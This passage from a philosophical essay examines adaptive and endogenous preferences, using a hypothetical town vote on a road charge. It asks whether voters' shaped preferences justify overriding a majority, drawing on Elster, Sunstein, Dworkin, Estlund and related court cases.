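The council would have to strike out 21 of these votes before the 40 supporters outnumbered the remaining opponents.

### Missing options

Elster's fox was the original example of an adaptive preference, but philosophers now mostly use the term for the preferences of people living under oppression. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, takes one such case from the philosopher Serene Khader. A young woman in a very conservative society goes hungry so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need, and she prefers it that way.

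Enoch thinks many supposed cases of adaptive preference turn out not to be adaptive once we ask what alternative the person has in mind. A woman who becomes a man's third wife may prefer that to staying unmarried in the same community. If so, she has chosen the best of some bad options, and her preference may be entirely her own. It is adaptive in his sense only if she prefers polygamy even to life in a more equal society, and does so because she lacks that option. A woman who would like to leave but stays because she would lose too much has not adapted her preferences either. Enoch says that taking away her best option without improving the others would add insult to injury.

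Similarly, the five opponents who would take a bus oppose the charge because they would have to pay it, and the council could help them by running a bus. Only the two who have talked themselves out of wanting a bus resemble the fox.

Contentment is poor evidence that people's preferences have adapted. Enoch mentions research finding that people with permanent colostomies are happier than they had expected to be, and happier than patients whose colostomies are temporary. The permanent patients would still rather live without one. Similarly, a survey finding that residents are content with a town centre full of cars would not show that they had stopped wanting a quieter one.

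### False beliefs, habits and short-sightedness

Twelve opponents of the charge have the wrong traffic forecast. A voter's preference is defective in this way if she both holds a false belief and would vote differently without it. Someone may learn that her journey will be shorter and still vote against the charge because she also doesn't want to pay. The council could find out who would change their vote by giving everyone the correct forecast and holding the vote again, as a soft paternalist would.

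The four unwilling drivers have a second-order preference, a preference about which preferences to have or to act on. They want to drive but wish they didn't. Smokers who wish they could stop are the usual example. Porat (2021), in *Changing People's Preferences by the State and the Law*, cites a study in which 68 per cent of employees said they were saving less than they ideally should. Such answers need some caution, because telling a researcher that one ought to save more takes no effort. An employee who turns down an easy way to save more may be happier with her spending than she admits.

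Short-sightedness, or myopia, can keep a habit going. Suppose that switching to a bicycle would cause a driver 10 points of discomfort in the first month and then bring her 2 points of benefit in every later month. Over a year she would gain 12 points. If she looks only three months ahead, she sees a loss of 6 and keeps driving. This counts as a mistake only if the points reflect how she herself values comfort, money and health. If an official chose them, they may just reflect the official's own liking for cycling.

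As Porat reads his 1986 article, Sunstein defended intervening to change private preferences mostly where a collective-action problem prevents a desirable change, meaning that people would gain by acting together but cannot manage it separately. Adaptation to segregation, one of Sunstein's examples, fits this condition because no Black family could open up a segregated town by itself. Habit and myopia fit only if the condition is interpreted broadly. Sunstein has elsewhere described them as collective-action problems within one person, who each morning would rather leave the effort to a later self.

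On either version, the state may step in only if the change is desirable and the people concerned cannot bring it about themselves. The second condition, about collective action, provides no standard for what makes a change desirable. It is also harder to meet in the town than in a market, because voting is a way of acting together and the residents have just voted.

### Influences that have to stay hidden

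Elster thought that adaptive preferences like the fox's undermine autonomy, but that people can also deliberately change what they want and remain autonomous. A runner with a ruined knee, for example, might set out to learn to love swimming. Elster called this character planning, and he wanted a procedural test to distinguish it from adaptive preference formation.

Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that Elster never found a way to tell defective preferences from those that merely have causes. Elster treated autonomy as whatever remains after removing desires that came from irrational processes. That is circular, because one must already know what autonomy is to say which processes damage it. In Elster's example, a fox stops wanting grapes it can't reach. This change can't be defective just because it was unconscious, since people also become hungry and sleepy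 without consciously deciding to.

Elster also suggested that in character planning a person's higher-order preferences shape her lower ones. Here Colburn uses an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A wife does not want to wash the dishes, but she has learned to want to be obedient, so she wants to lose her reluctance. Her reluctance seems more her own than her wish to obey, which may itself be an adaptation to a society with little room for independent women. Checking that wish against a third-order preference doesn't solve the problem, because that preference may have adapted too. Anyone who uses this test eventually has to trust some preference for a reason other than its rank. The same problem arises for the four unwilling drivers, who may wish they drove less only because their friends disapprove of cars.

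Colburn's own test is whether a preference depends on a covert influence, meaning one that would stop explaining the preference if the person knew about it. Suppose a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, too quickly for anyone to notice, and people queue for ice cream in the interval. If the manager told them about the frames, some would find their own reasons for wanting ice cream and others would regard the desire as an unwelcome craving. Either way, the frames alone would no longer explain a sincere preference. The runner passes the test because she knows why she took up swimming. So does a scientist who never consciously weighed her career against the piano but could explain her choice if asked.

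In the town, the test picks out the five people who saw the advertisements and the two who scorn buses. It is much less clear what the test implies for the 31 who like free driving. If one of them says, "I'm used to it and I like it," nothing is hidden. If she says that roads are free by nature, but really thinks so because she has never paid for one, the influence may well be covert. To tell, the council would have to know both the true cause of her opinion and how she would react to hearing it.

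### Unjust conditions and harmful objects

Procedural tests can miss the fact that the hungry woman is starving, which seems to be the worst thing about her preference. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum starts from a list of things every person should be able to do and be, such as having good health and taking part in politics. In her view, if a woman lacks one of them, her satisfaction does not make the lack acceptable. Khader considers both the content of preferences and their history, looking for ones at odds with basic flourishing that people formed in bad conditions and would probably give up in better ones. She treats the suspicion that a preference is of this kind mainly as a reason to talk with the person, who may be bargaining shrewdly with the few options she has.

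A substantive test requires an account of what is good for people, but not a reconstruction of anyone's past. The result depends on how demanding the account is. All 60 opponents would probably pass a test of basic flourishing, since free driving doesn't cause anyone to starve. A health official who thinks everyone should walk more could fail all 60, including the man who has read the forecast and objects on principle.

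Enoch draws the line differently. He argues that adaptive preferences lack autonomy when injustice has shaped them. A teenager who finds she has no talent for composing, and comes to prefer philosophy even to the musical career she cannot have, has adapted to a limit that wrongs nobody, whereas the hungry woman has adapted to limits that wrong her. This test requires a theory of justice as well as a history of the preference, and it could have an awkward result in the town. Perhaps, because their street is poor, the council never ran a bus to the two people who scorn buses. Injustice would then have shaped their preference, and the council would be discounting their votes because of its own unfairness.

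### The case for changing preferences on purpose

Porat goes further than Sunstein, arguing that a state can sometimes do more for welfare by changing what people want than by giving them what they already want. If people lost their taste for sugary food, they would be healthier, and some of the resources used to make it could satisfy other wants.

He describes seven kinds of case in which the usual objections weaken. A preference may harm other people, as racism does, and spread from parents to children. Merchants may have cultivated it for profit. The person may wish she did not have it. She may have developed it because she lacked opportunities. She may have lacked information or reasoned badly. People may be stuck with a preference that each would give up only if the others did too. Finally, the state may be preventing a preference from forming, for instance by forbidding anyone born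 after 2005 to smoke.

Only some of these reasons involve a defect in a preference. There may be nothing wrong with a man's love of drumming, but if he plays at midnight, his neighbours can still ask the council to stop him. Protecting children from exhaust fumes is likewise a reason based on harm to others.

Porat considers four objections: that changing preferences violates personal freedom, that governments will abuse the power, that the state should be neutral about how people live, and that nobody can tell whether the change will do good. He thinks the freedom objection fails in all seven kinds of case, and says the state adds to people's freedom when it counteracts merchants or helps a smoker who wants to stop. His argument is convincing for the smoker who asks for help, but weaker for someone who lacked opportunities and now likes her life, because the state has to claim that she would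 have liked something else.

He leaves the other three objections to be settled case by case. He thinks the danger of abuse is smaller when the state only offers people new opportunities, and that uncertainty is no obstacle where the benefits of intervening are clear, as with smoking. His only answer on neutrality is the general point that laws shape preferences anyway and should do so openly. He concedes in a footnote that one could accept laws' unavoidable side effects on preferences and still object to changing preferences deliberately.

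Uncertainty is a serious problem for a road charge. A council that only wants to satisfy existing preferences needs to know what they are. As Porat himself explains, a council that wants to change them has to compare how much people get from satisfying their old preferences with how much they would get from satisfying the new ones. For the 18 residents who would come to support the charge, it would have to weigh their pleasure in free driving against their later pleasure in quieter streets, and ballots don't record either pleasure.

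The methods Porat discusses range from coercing people directly to making new opportunities available. Israel could, for example, make its universities more accessible to ultra-Orthodox Jews, in the hope that they would come to want a different education for their children. Like running a bus, many of these methods don't involve acting against a vote. Imposing the charge so that people will learn to like it is coercive, and coercion can backfire. Porat gives the example of Prohibition in the United States, which strengthened many people's desire for alcohol.

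### What a bad origin proves

Neither Colburn nor Enoch requires a preference to be completely independent of social influence. The common objection to all procedural tests, that no preference is free of social influence, defeats only tests that require such independence. A daughter who loves chess because her father taught her has a preference with a social cause, and she can be fully aware of that cause.

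The objection from origins is more damaging. It holds that the history of a preference doesn't settle whether it is wise. *Colburn on covert influences*, a 2011 reply in *Utilitas*, argues that Colburn never shows that anything is wrong with preferences formed through covert influence. In *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective*, Colburn (2015) makes the strong claim that satisfying a preference makes a person's life go better only if the preference has no covert explanation. That is hard to accept in every case. If a hidden advertisement makes a lonely man want to join a choir, joining may still do him a great deal of good.

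A hidden cause does seem to weaken the case for deferring to a preference as the person's own judgement. But we can't infer from the cause alone what she would have judged without it. If three in five residents who never saw the car-park advertisements oppose the charge, about three of the five who did see them would probably have opposed it anyway. Correcting their votes on that basis would change the result from 60–40 to 58–42.

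The tests apply to officials as well. A council that has no power to raise other taxes may have persuaded itself that a road charge is what the town needs, as the fox persuaded himself that the grapes he couldn't reach were sour. Lobbyists may have influenced councillors in ways they haven't noticed. Lacking something can also make people want it too much, which Elster called counteradaptive preference. Some of the 40 supporters have never known a quiet town centre and may be idealising it.

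### Counting the 60 again

The table shows how many opponents each test picks out and how the vote would stand, opponents first, if the council struck them out.

| Test | Opponents picked out | Remaining vote | Evidence the council would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation to missing options | 2 | 58–40 | Why they came to dislike buses, and what they would choose if one ran |
| False information | 12 | 48–40 | A reliable forecast, and proof that it would change their votes |
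| Habit against one's own wishes | 4 | 56–40 | Signs that they really want to drive less, beyond saying so |
| Covert influence | 7 to 38 | 53–40 to 22–40 | The real cause of each opinion, and the person's reaction to learning it |
| Unjust conditions | 0 to 2 | 60–40 to 58–40 | A theory of justice, and proof that injustice changed the preference as well as the options |
| Harm to the person | 0 to 60 | 60–40 to 0–40 | An account of what is good for people, and evidence about health and travel |

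The tests with fairly definite results leave the majority in place. Others could overturn it, but only when read most broadly, and then the outcome depends on a guess about hidden causes or on the council's idea of a good life. The council could instead combine the narrower tests and exclude everyone whose preference is misinformed, manipulated, adapted or unwillingly habitual. That would remove 23 opponents, and the charge would win 40 to 37. But if the same tests also excluded four supporters, it would lose 37 to 36.

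The council could not do this calculation in practice, because nobody can read the residents' minds. Enoch warns that it is very hard to know which description fits a particular person, and that finding out may require a morally unacceptable inquiry. The town's officials would have to ask residents how they voted and why, then decide whose reasons were good enough to count, which is much of what a secret ballot is meant to prevent.

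## From overriding consumers to overriding voters

A council that sorts through its voters' reasons is using an argument that Sunstein made mostly about shoppers, smokers and television viewers. In *Democracy and Shifting Preferences*, Sunstein (1993) described three kinds of case in which a government should override private preferences "as expressed in consumption choices". They involve collective judgements, such as altruistic aims and beliefs about social justice, that people hold but don't act on when they shop; adaptive preferences; and habits that leave a person worse off over a lifetime. In all three, a majority can pass a law against private choices, including its own members' choices, without anyone having to act against a vote.

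### Citizens who vote against what they buy

A man may watch quiz shows every evening and still vote for a law that makes broadcasters carry more news. On Sunstein's view, the legislature may follow his vote rather than his viewing habits. He may have a second-order preference, wishing he watched more news but knowing that he won't while another channel is showing a quiz. Or he may be happy with his own viewing but want his neighbours to be better informed because they vote too, or be willing to give up an hour of quizzes only if everyone else does. In the last two cases, the law doesn't correct his preferences, because it gives him something he already wants and can't get by changing what he watches.

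His vote can be a worse guide to what he wants than his choice of programmes. Suppose the law would deprive him of enjoyment worth £50 a year, and his vote has one chance in 1,000 of deciding the matter. Voting for it means an expected loss of only 5p, so he can have the satisfaction of standing up for serious television with almost no sacrifice. When he chooses a quiz show, his choice determines what he watches. *Democracy and Decision* (1993), by the economist Geoffrey Brennan and the philosopher Loren Lomasky, develops this kind of argument, which makes it risky to assume that votes reflect people's better selves more than purchases do. A legislature can still follow the vote because voters have the right to make broadcasting law, but that defence relies on legitimacy and would not help a council that wanted to set a vote aside.

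### Binding oneself and binding the neighbours

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs to be released. The song will make him want to be untied, and he decides in advance, by his own standard, to discount that wish.

In *Ulysses Revisited*, a chapter of *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster lists passion, changes in preference, and time-inconsistency, which includes the tendency to drop a plan when it is time to carry it out, as reasons people limit their own future choices. To protect themselves, people remove an option, make it more expensive, delay it, or avoid finding out that it exists. A legislature can do each of these things for everyone at once with a ban, a tax, a waiting period or a restriction on advertising.

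Philosophers have long applied the story of Ulysses to states. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster quotes the seventeenth-century philosopher Spinoza, who compared kings to Ulysses. A king tells his judges to apply the law even if he later orders otherwise, and they obey him by refusing the later order. The king gives both orders himself, but a majority that binds itself also binds the people it outvoted.

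Suppose 55 of the town's 100 residents spend more on the slot machines in the pubs than they think they should, and vote to have the machines removed. Fifteen others play for a few pounds on Fridays, enjoy it and vote against. The remaining 30 don't play and don't vote. The 55 have dealt with their own weakness, but the 15 can no longer play because of a weakness they don't share.

Sunstein replies that somebody's wishes have to give way in either case. A majority that could never write its considered judgements into law would lose an important part of governing itself. But he would generally let it close off the minority's choices only where less restrictive means, including private arrangements, would not achieve the same end. For example, some places keep registers that compulsive gamblers can join so that casinos will turn them away. If pubs could run such a register, the 55 could bind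 themselves and leave the 15 alone, so Sunstein's condition would count against the ban. A resident can't sign up for a quiet town centre in the same way, because other people's cars would still be in it.

Elster came to think he had taken the comparison between Ulysses and a society too seriously. In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound*, he credits the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip with the remark that "in politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others". Elster finds this too stark, but closer to the truth than the view that self-binding is the essence of making a constitution. He points out that even Ulysses put wax in his rowers' ears. In *Legislatures as Constituent Assemblies*, Elster (2009) asks whether a legislature that writes a constitution binds itself or binds others to gain more freedom of action. A governing party that expects to lose the next election, for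 example, has an obvious reason to limit what its successors can do.

Holmes (2012), in *Constitutions and Constitutionalism*, finds a deeper problem with the analogy. Ulysses could make decisions and have his crew obey them before anyone tied him up, but a population can't decide anything together until it has a rule for deciding, such as majority rule, and a boundary between members and outsiders. Before the town could vote on slot machines, someone had already settled that residents could vote and people from the next village could not.

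Holmes accepts that political self-binding sometimes happens. Governments commit themselves to repaying loans because lenders then charge them less interest, so a small group that can already act together may bind itself for its own advantage.

A majority that sincerely wants to bind itself still needs a way to do it. *Parchment and Politics*, an article in the Harvard Law Review, asks what could replace Ulysses's ropes, and gives the example of a popular president who faces constitutional limits on something that he and most citizens want done. If the town bans the slot machines from returning for ten years, a later majority may repeal the ban before the ten years are up. The thesis *Ulysses Rebound* defends constitutional precommitment against this worry and against the complaint that it binds other people. It argues that whether someone is committed often lies outside that person's control.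 Newcomers to a town do seem to acquire some obligations that way, but it is harder to believe that the Friday players have acquired an obligation to be protected from a temptation they can handle.

If Elster's later view is right, the 55 have bound the whole town, including 15 people who like gambling and could do it safely. The ban may still be a good law, but its supporters have to justify it to the 15 on some ground other than self-binding, such as what gambling does to players' children.

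### Courts and preferences that the law has produced

In the cases so far, a majority has imposed a policy on everyone, including itself. Sunstein also used the argument against majority choices. In his 1986 article he held that courts may deal better than legislatures with preferences that the law has produced, because legislators respond to demand and citizens seldom demand laws contrary to their existing preferences. In a town where a majority would support either free driving or the road charge once it was in force, a councillor gains nothing by proposing a change, but a judge with a secure job can act without public demand.

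However, the absence of demand is weak evidence that anything is wrong, because people who live under a good law don't demand its repeal either. "Seldom" also leaves room for important exceptions. The US Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964 after Black Americans and their allies had campaigned for years against segregation, although many white voters had grown up thinking segregation was normal.

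Judges also grew up under the laws they judge. Sunstein's argument gives them more freedom to act against prevailing preferences, but no way of escaping the influences that produced those preferences. They face some of the same difficulties in reaching a decision as well. Grofman (1993), in *Public Choice, Civic Republicanism, and American Politics*, replies to scholars who want courts to correct legislatures because majority voting is unstable. He argues that most of the same problems arise whenever a majority of judges has to agree on what a text means. Suppose three judges rank three readings of a statute:

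| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | A | B | C |
| Judge 2 | B | C | A |
| Judge 3 | C | A | B |

If two of three judges prefer reading A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, the court has no stable majority for any reading. Grofman thinks such cycles are much rarer in real legislatures than theorists have supposed, and they may be rare in courts too. His argument weakens the claim that courts are generally better at deciding than legislatures. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron also stresses that judges settle disagreements by voting.

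Grofman also separates preferences, which are matters of taste, from judgements, such as weather forecasts, which can be better or worse by some criterion. The difference matters for comparing a court with an electorate because the Condorcet jury theorem applies if a vote expresses judgements. When voters decide independently between two options, and each is more likely than not to choose the better one, the chance that the majority chooses it approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority of a nine-member court is right about 73 per cent of the time, and a majority of an electorate of 101 is right about 98 per cent of the time.

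This calculation is unreliable when voters share influences. If all 101 voters learned about roads from the same years of free driving, their mistakes may coincide, in which case adding more such voters helps much less. But replacing them with nine judges who have driven on the same free roads doesn't make the mistakes independent.

### Two cases about prejudice

In *City of Cleburne v. Cleburne Living Center* (1985), the United States Supreme Court reviewed a Texas city's refusal to permit a group home for 13 people with intellectual disabilities. The city council had voted 3 to 1 against the home, partly because most nearby property owners objected. The city would have allowed a nursing home or a block of flats on the same site without a permit of this kind. The Court found that requiring one for this home appeared to rest on irrational prejudice, and held that the neighbours' negative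 attitudes and unsupported fears could not justify it. It added that even the whole electorate, voting in a referendum, could not order the city to violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

A year earlier, the Supreme Court had decided *Palmore v. Sidoti*, a custody dispute between divorced white parents in Florida. A judge had taken their young daughter away from her mother, who had moved in with a Black man and then married him, and given custody to the father. The judge expected other people's prejudice to make the girl suffer, though he did not question the parents' devotion or the new husband's respectability. The Court unanimously reversed his decision, holding that private biases may be beyond the reach of the law but that the law may not give effect to them. Since nobody had voted on the girl's custody, the Court overrode a judge who had deferred to public hostility,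 not a majority choice.

Endogeneity is part of the background to both cases. Florida forbade marriages between Black and white people until 1967, which must have encouraged the prejudice that the custody judge had in mind. In a separate opinion in *Cleburne*, Justice Thurgood Marshall argued that the long isolation of people with intellectual disabilities had perpetuated ignorance and fear of them.

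The Court's main reasoning did not depend on this history. Even if every neighbour in Cleburne had come to fear the home's future residents without the influence of any law, the city would still have denied 13 people a home because others disliked them. By contrast, if neighbours liked low houses because zoning rules had never allowed tall ones, an American court would be very unlikely to strike down a height limit on the ground that the law had produced their preference. The Court decided both cases on the basis of the wrong done to other people. Endogeneity helps to explain why those people might need a court, since majority voting is unlikely to end a prejudice that laws have sustained.

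### Leaving some preferences out of the count

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed a distinction that fits *Cleburne* better than endogeneity does. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) he separated personal preferences, which concern a person's own enjoyment of goods and opportunities, from external preferences, which concern how other people should fare. In one of his examples, residents choose between a swimming pool and a theatre. Suppose 45 would use the theatre and 40 would use the pool. Another 15 would use neither but favour the pool because they admire athletes, so the pool wins by 55 to 45. The swimmers' wishes then count for more than the theatregoers' because other people think well of swimmers. Dworkin objected that a method that claims to count everyone equally can't allow this. By the same reasoning, a disabled person's chance of finding a home shouldn't depend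 on whether the neighbours like her.

This test does not depend on where preferences came from, and it excludes kind ones as well as cruel ones. Suppose 20 of the 40 supporters of the road charge have no children and want it only so that other people's children can breathe cleaner air. Leaving out their external preferences would turn a vote of 60 to 40 into one of 60 to 20. Sunstein's argument would tend to count those preferences, because altruistic aims are among the collective judgements he wants the law to act on. Anyone who uses both theories needs a moral reason for counting concern for other people's children but not contempt for disabled neighbours.

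Dworkin thought personal and external preferences were too entangled for officials to strike the external ones from ballots, so he argued instead for individual rights. These rights take certain decisions away from the majority because external preferences are especially likely to determine them.

When economists launder preferences, they usually remove the effects of mistakes. The political theorist Robert Goodin defended a broader version of this practice in his 1986 essay *Laundering Preferences*, which distinguished filters on what goes into a collective decision from filters on what comes out. A bill of rights filters the output by ruling out certain results, and a judge can often apply it without knowing why people voted as they did. An input filter excludes certain preferences from the count, so someone has to find out which preferences people have.

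Goodin hoped that people would do much of this laundering themselves, because having to defend their demands in public discourages mean or selfish ones. A man at a public meeting may hesitate to say that he doesn't want those people on his street, but he may also find a more respectable reason. Cleburne's council mentioned that the site for the group home lay on a flood plain, but the city did not require the same permit for a nursing home there.

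### The indoctrinated majority

The German-American philosopher Herbert Marcuse drew a far more radical conclusion in his 1965 essay *Repressive Tolerance*. He argued that governments and media owners in rich industrial societies had shaped people's thinking so thoroughly that open debate no longer helped them see what was wrong, and that tolerating every opinion equally therefore protected the existing order. He proposed withdrawing freedom of speech and assembly from movements that promoted aggression, armament, or racial or religious discrimination, or that opposed extending public services such as medical care.

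Sunstein relies on public deliberation to examine people's preferences, but Marcuse thought that indoctrination had spoiled deliberation too, so a new vote after a better debate would not satisfy him. He accepted that opening the way to a genuine democracy might require apparently undemocratic means, and he would have let people who had learned to think rationally and autonomously decide which movements to suppress.

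People who treat disagreement about who is indoctrinated as a sign of indoctrination can't be corrected, because they disqualify anyone who disagrees. The claim that indoctrination determines political preferences also seems exaggerated, since even East Germany's much tighter control of schools and broadcasting did not win most of its people over to the ruling party's successor. Marcuse may have been right that wealth and media ownership distort debate, but that is a reason to add newspapers before reducing the number of political parties.

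Isaiah Berlin, the British historian of ideas, had described the danger in his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*. Someone who believes that people have a real self, distinct from the one that speaks and votes, can ignore what they say they want and coerce them in its name. Berlin did not claim that coercing someone for her own good is always wrong, and he allowed that it might sometimes benefit a person too blind to see where her good lies. But he thought it a monstrous further step to claim that nobody has coerced her, because her real self has already agreed.

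Berlin's warning applies to correction. A mayor who tells residents that they voted against the charge, and that she will introduce it anyway, at least admits she is overriding them. They can argue with her and vote her out. If she instead says, perhaps on the basis of the same forecast, that the town really wants the charge, she treats their opposition as a misunderstanding of their own minds.

### Ferejohn's answer to Sunstein

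The political scientist John Ferejohn replied to Sunstein in *Must Preferences Be Respected in a Democracy?* by examining two views on which government attempts to influence preferences are suspect. Sunstein's own target was the subjective welfarist view, which treats people as if they had complete preferences formed before and independently of society and the state. It also holds that public action gets its authority only from individual agreement. On the surface, this view implies that government should leave preferences alone, because intervention looks ineffective at best and nobody has agreed to it.

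Ferejohn argues that even this view need not generally count against intervention, depending on what "preferences" means. A smoker might want both a long life and a cigarette after lunch. If her preferences include every passing desire, a campaign to put her off cigarettes interferes with them. If her preferences are the more basic aims that her desires serve, the campaign may help satisfy them, and she might well agree to it.

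The other view, which Ferejohn calls Burkean, accepts that social, economic and political arrangements shape what people want. The Burkean's doubts are practical. A government's effects on preferences are hard to predict, and even politicians who knew them might be unwilling or unable to choose well, so it is dangerous to give a coercive body permission to try. A conservative Burkean may conclude that the government should keep out because it will tend to get things wrong.

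Ferejohn replies that this scepticism should also apply to markets and social customs, since they shape preferences too. Nothing in the Burkean view requires more suspicion of governments than of them. If the council does nothing about the roads, free driving and the car-park company's advertisements will continue to influence people's opinions, just as a road charge would. Defending either policy requires a satisfactory theory that predicts its likely results.

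His argument defeats any automatic preference for leaving things alone, but it doesn't automatically support intervention. A council that relies on it needs to forecast both what residents will want if it introduces the charge and what they will want if it doesn't. A forecast of 58 supporters under the charge covers only the first case. The council may find that opposition would fall to 45 without the charge once a new bus route opens, in which case it can wait and hold another vote.

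Governments and other influences also differ in power. The car-park company can advertise to the residents, who may ignore it, but the council can fine anyone who refuses to pay the charge. A Burkean can accept that the two are equally hard to predict and still demand more evidence from the council, because people have fewer ways to escape its mistakes.

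## Whether a vote still binds when the opinions behind it were shaped

However good the council's evidence about road charges is, 60 residents still voted against them. How much those votes should count depends on what the residents were doing when they voted. They may have been reporting what they want, judging which policy is better for the town, as jurors judge guilt, or exercising equal shares of authority over the roads, like joint owners voting on whether to sell a house. Few ballot papers make clear which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) notes a similar ambiguity in presidential elections, where the question could be who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy citizens' preferences.

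### Votes as reports of preferences

If the residents were reporting their preferences, the result matters as evidence of what would make them better off. Endogeneity weakens that evidence, because at least 18 of the 60 would report the opposite preference after a year with the charge. Ballots also measure preferences crudely, since a night cleaner who can't afford the charge counts the same as a man who would find it mildly annoying. If voting were only a way of collecting preferences, a council with a better method, such as a careful survey, could reasonably use that instead.

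But many defenders of democracy, including the philosopher Niko Kolodny, don't rely on this view of voting. His *Rule Over None II* (2014) begins by denying that the case for democracy is that it gives people what they want. Showing that voters' wants are endogenous therefore does little to weaken this kind of defence.

### Votes as judgements, and errors that voters share

If residents were judging what is best for the town, the Condorcet jury theorem seems to support the majority's choice, but only if their errors are independent. A secret ballot stops people from copying one another's votes, but they may all have read the same traffic forecast and share its errors. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent opinions?*, distinguish four kinds of independence and argue that the relevant one depends on how people formed their opinions.

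Suppose the facts residents share point towards the better policy three times in four. When they do, each resident has a 70 per cent chance of being right. When the facts are misleading, that chance falls to 30 per cent. On average, each resident is right 60 per cent of the time. The table compares the majority's chance of being right in this case with its chance if residents' errors were independent.

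| Number of voters | Independent errors | Shared facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 9 | 73% | 70% |
| 101 | 98% | 75% |
| 10,001 | Almost 100% | 75% |

When voters rely on the same facts, 101 voters do only slightly better than nine, and 10,001 do no better than 101. A large majority is almost certain to be right when those facts support the right answer and to be wrong when they mislead, so it can't be right more than 75 per cent of the time.

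This does not mean the mayor should trust herself instead. If she relies on the same facts as everyone else and disagrees with the 101, the majority will be right in three disagreements out of four. An outsider whose errors were independent of the town's would have to be right more than 75 per cent of the time to be the better guide. If the residents' errors were also independent of one another, the outsider would have to be right more than 98 per cent of the time. Shared influences therefore make it easier for an outsider to know better than the majority, but they don't help someone under the same influences. In a real town, nobody knows how often the shared facts mislead.

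Public debate leads people to rely on more similar sources, so their errors may coincide more often, but it also gives each of them more information. Residents who have never lived with a road charge might learn most from a visitor whose town has one.

The American political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels offer evidence that real voters share serious errors. In *Democracy for Realists* (2016), they argue that people vote largely out of party and group loyalty, judge governments on the last few months of the economy instead of the whole term, and punish governments for events no government controls. They estimate that 2.8 million people voted against Al Gore in 2000 because their states had been too wet or too dry, and that Woodrow Wilson lost about three percentage points in New Jersey's beach counties in 1916 after sharks had killed several swimmers.

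The shark result is doubtful. Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall (2018) looked at fatal attacks throughout American history and found little evidence that they affect presidential elections. But even without that result, the evidence on party loyalty and short memories makes it hard to treat an electorate as a very large and careful jury. Achen and Bartels think democracy would work better if people were more equal economically and socially, and they don't infer that somebody else should rule.

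The theorem also assumes that one answer is correct however people vote. This holds for questions about journey times, but perhaps not for objections on principle.

### Votes as equal shares of authority

A citizen who loses a vote may ask why she should accept a result she thinks is wrong. Waldron (2006), in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, divides her complaint into two questions: why those people, and not she, made the decision, and why the procedure didn't give more weight to the people who agreed with her. Defenders of democracy can reasonably answer that she did take part, either directly or by helping to elect the legislature, and that majority rule gave her opinion as much weight as it could while giving everyone else's the same.

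Neither answer depends on the majority being right or on where its opinions came from. Both are just as strong if she learns that her neighbours like free driving because they grew up with it.

Waldron asks the same questions about courts that can refuse to apply laws. Judges vote too, but they are there to do a job and represent nobody, so they have no claim to the equal say that citizens have. He also sees no sign that courts protect rights better than legislatures. When the House of Commons debated an abortion bill in 1966, the debate filled about 100 pages of the official record and dealt directly with the moral and practical questions. In *Roe v. Wade* (1973), the Supreme Court gave those moral questions a few paragraphs in an opinion of about 50 pages. Waldron thinks this is typical, because judges have to show that the law authorises their decision. The comparison somewhat favours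 Parliament, since he chose one of its better debates, and he admits that legislators sometimes reason disgracefully.

The philosopher Thomas Christiano bases the authority of a vote on what he calls public equality. In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* (2011), he argues that people who disagree about justice must still live under common laws, and that those laws should treat them as equals in a way they can all see. Giving everyone an equal say in making the laws does this. If the council discounts 60 residents' votes because of their upbringing, those residents can see that the council is not treating them as equals, even if its forecast is excellent.

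Kolodny (2023) argues that people have claims against being made anyone's inferior, and that these claims explain why democracy is valuable and what is objectionable about paternalism. On this view, the mayor could give the residents better roads and still wrong them by placing her judgement above theirs. *Democracy and Social Equality* argues instead that unequal political power is at most contingently connected to social inequality. People can take orders without being inferior, just as a patient may do whatever her surgeon tells her and still be his equal at the football club.

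### Knowing better and having the right to decide

The patient, however, agreed to the operation, while most people never consented to their government, as the philosopher David Estlund points out in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*. He adds that expertise has long been a tempting substitute for consent. Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the step from knowing better to having a right to rule. In *The Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), a reply to the economist Bryan Caplan, he asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" If being right were enough, Catholics would have a right to rule everyone else if Catholicism was true. If they were also powerful enough, only their own opinion on whether it was true would matter.

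Estlund accepts that some people know more than others. But he requires that any claim to authority based on greater wisdom be acceptable to everyone whose views are neither crazy nor vicious, including people who are mistaken. *Why Not Epistocracy?* applies this requirement to Mill's proposal to give educated citizens extra votes. Estlund grants that a well-educated population will tend to govern itself better. But it doesn't follow that the educated members of a mixed population should have more votes, because they may share biases of race or class that cancel out what they have learned. Similarly, the town's traffic engineers may know more than anyone about roads but share a bias because they all live within walking distance of the centre.

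The American philosopher Jason Brennan defends epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* describes an article in which he argues that uninformed and irrational people should not have the vote. Brennan denies that he commits Estlund's fallacy, because he claims that incompetence disqualifies people from ruling others, not that expertise entitles anyone to rule. He compares voters to jurors. It is unjust to imprison a man on the verdict of a jury that ignored the evidence, and Brennan thinks it is also unjust to make people live under laws chosen by voters who know nothing about those laws.

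The comparison is strong, because voters exercise power over other people. But disqualifying some of them leaves the rest in charge, and someone has to write the test of competence. Officials in the American South once used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting, so people who fail such a test have good reason to ask who designed it.

Brennan's argument also gives the council little help with the 60. It supports a general test before an election, whereas a council that tests voters after counting their votes can choose the test that produces the result it wants. Voters with endogenous preferences can also still be competent. An exam on traffic policy might identify the 12 residents who believe the wrong forecast, but the 31 who simply like free driving could get full marks.

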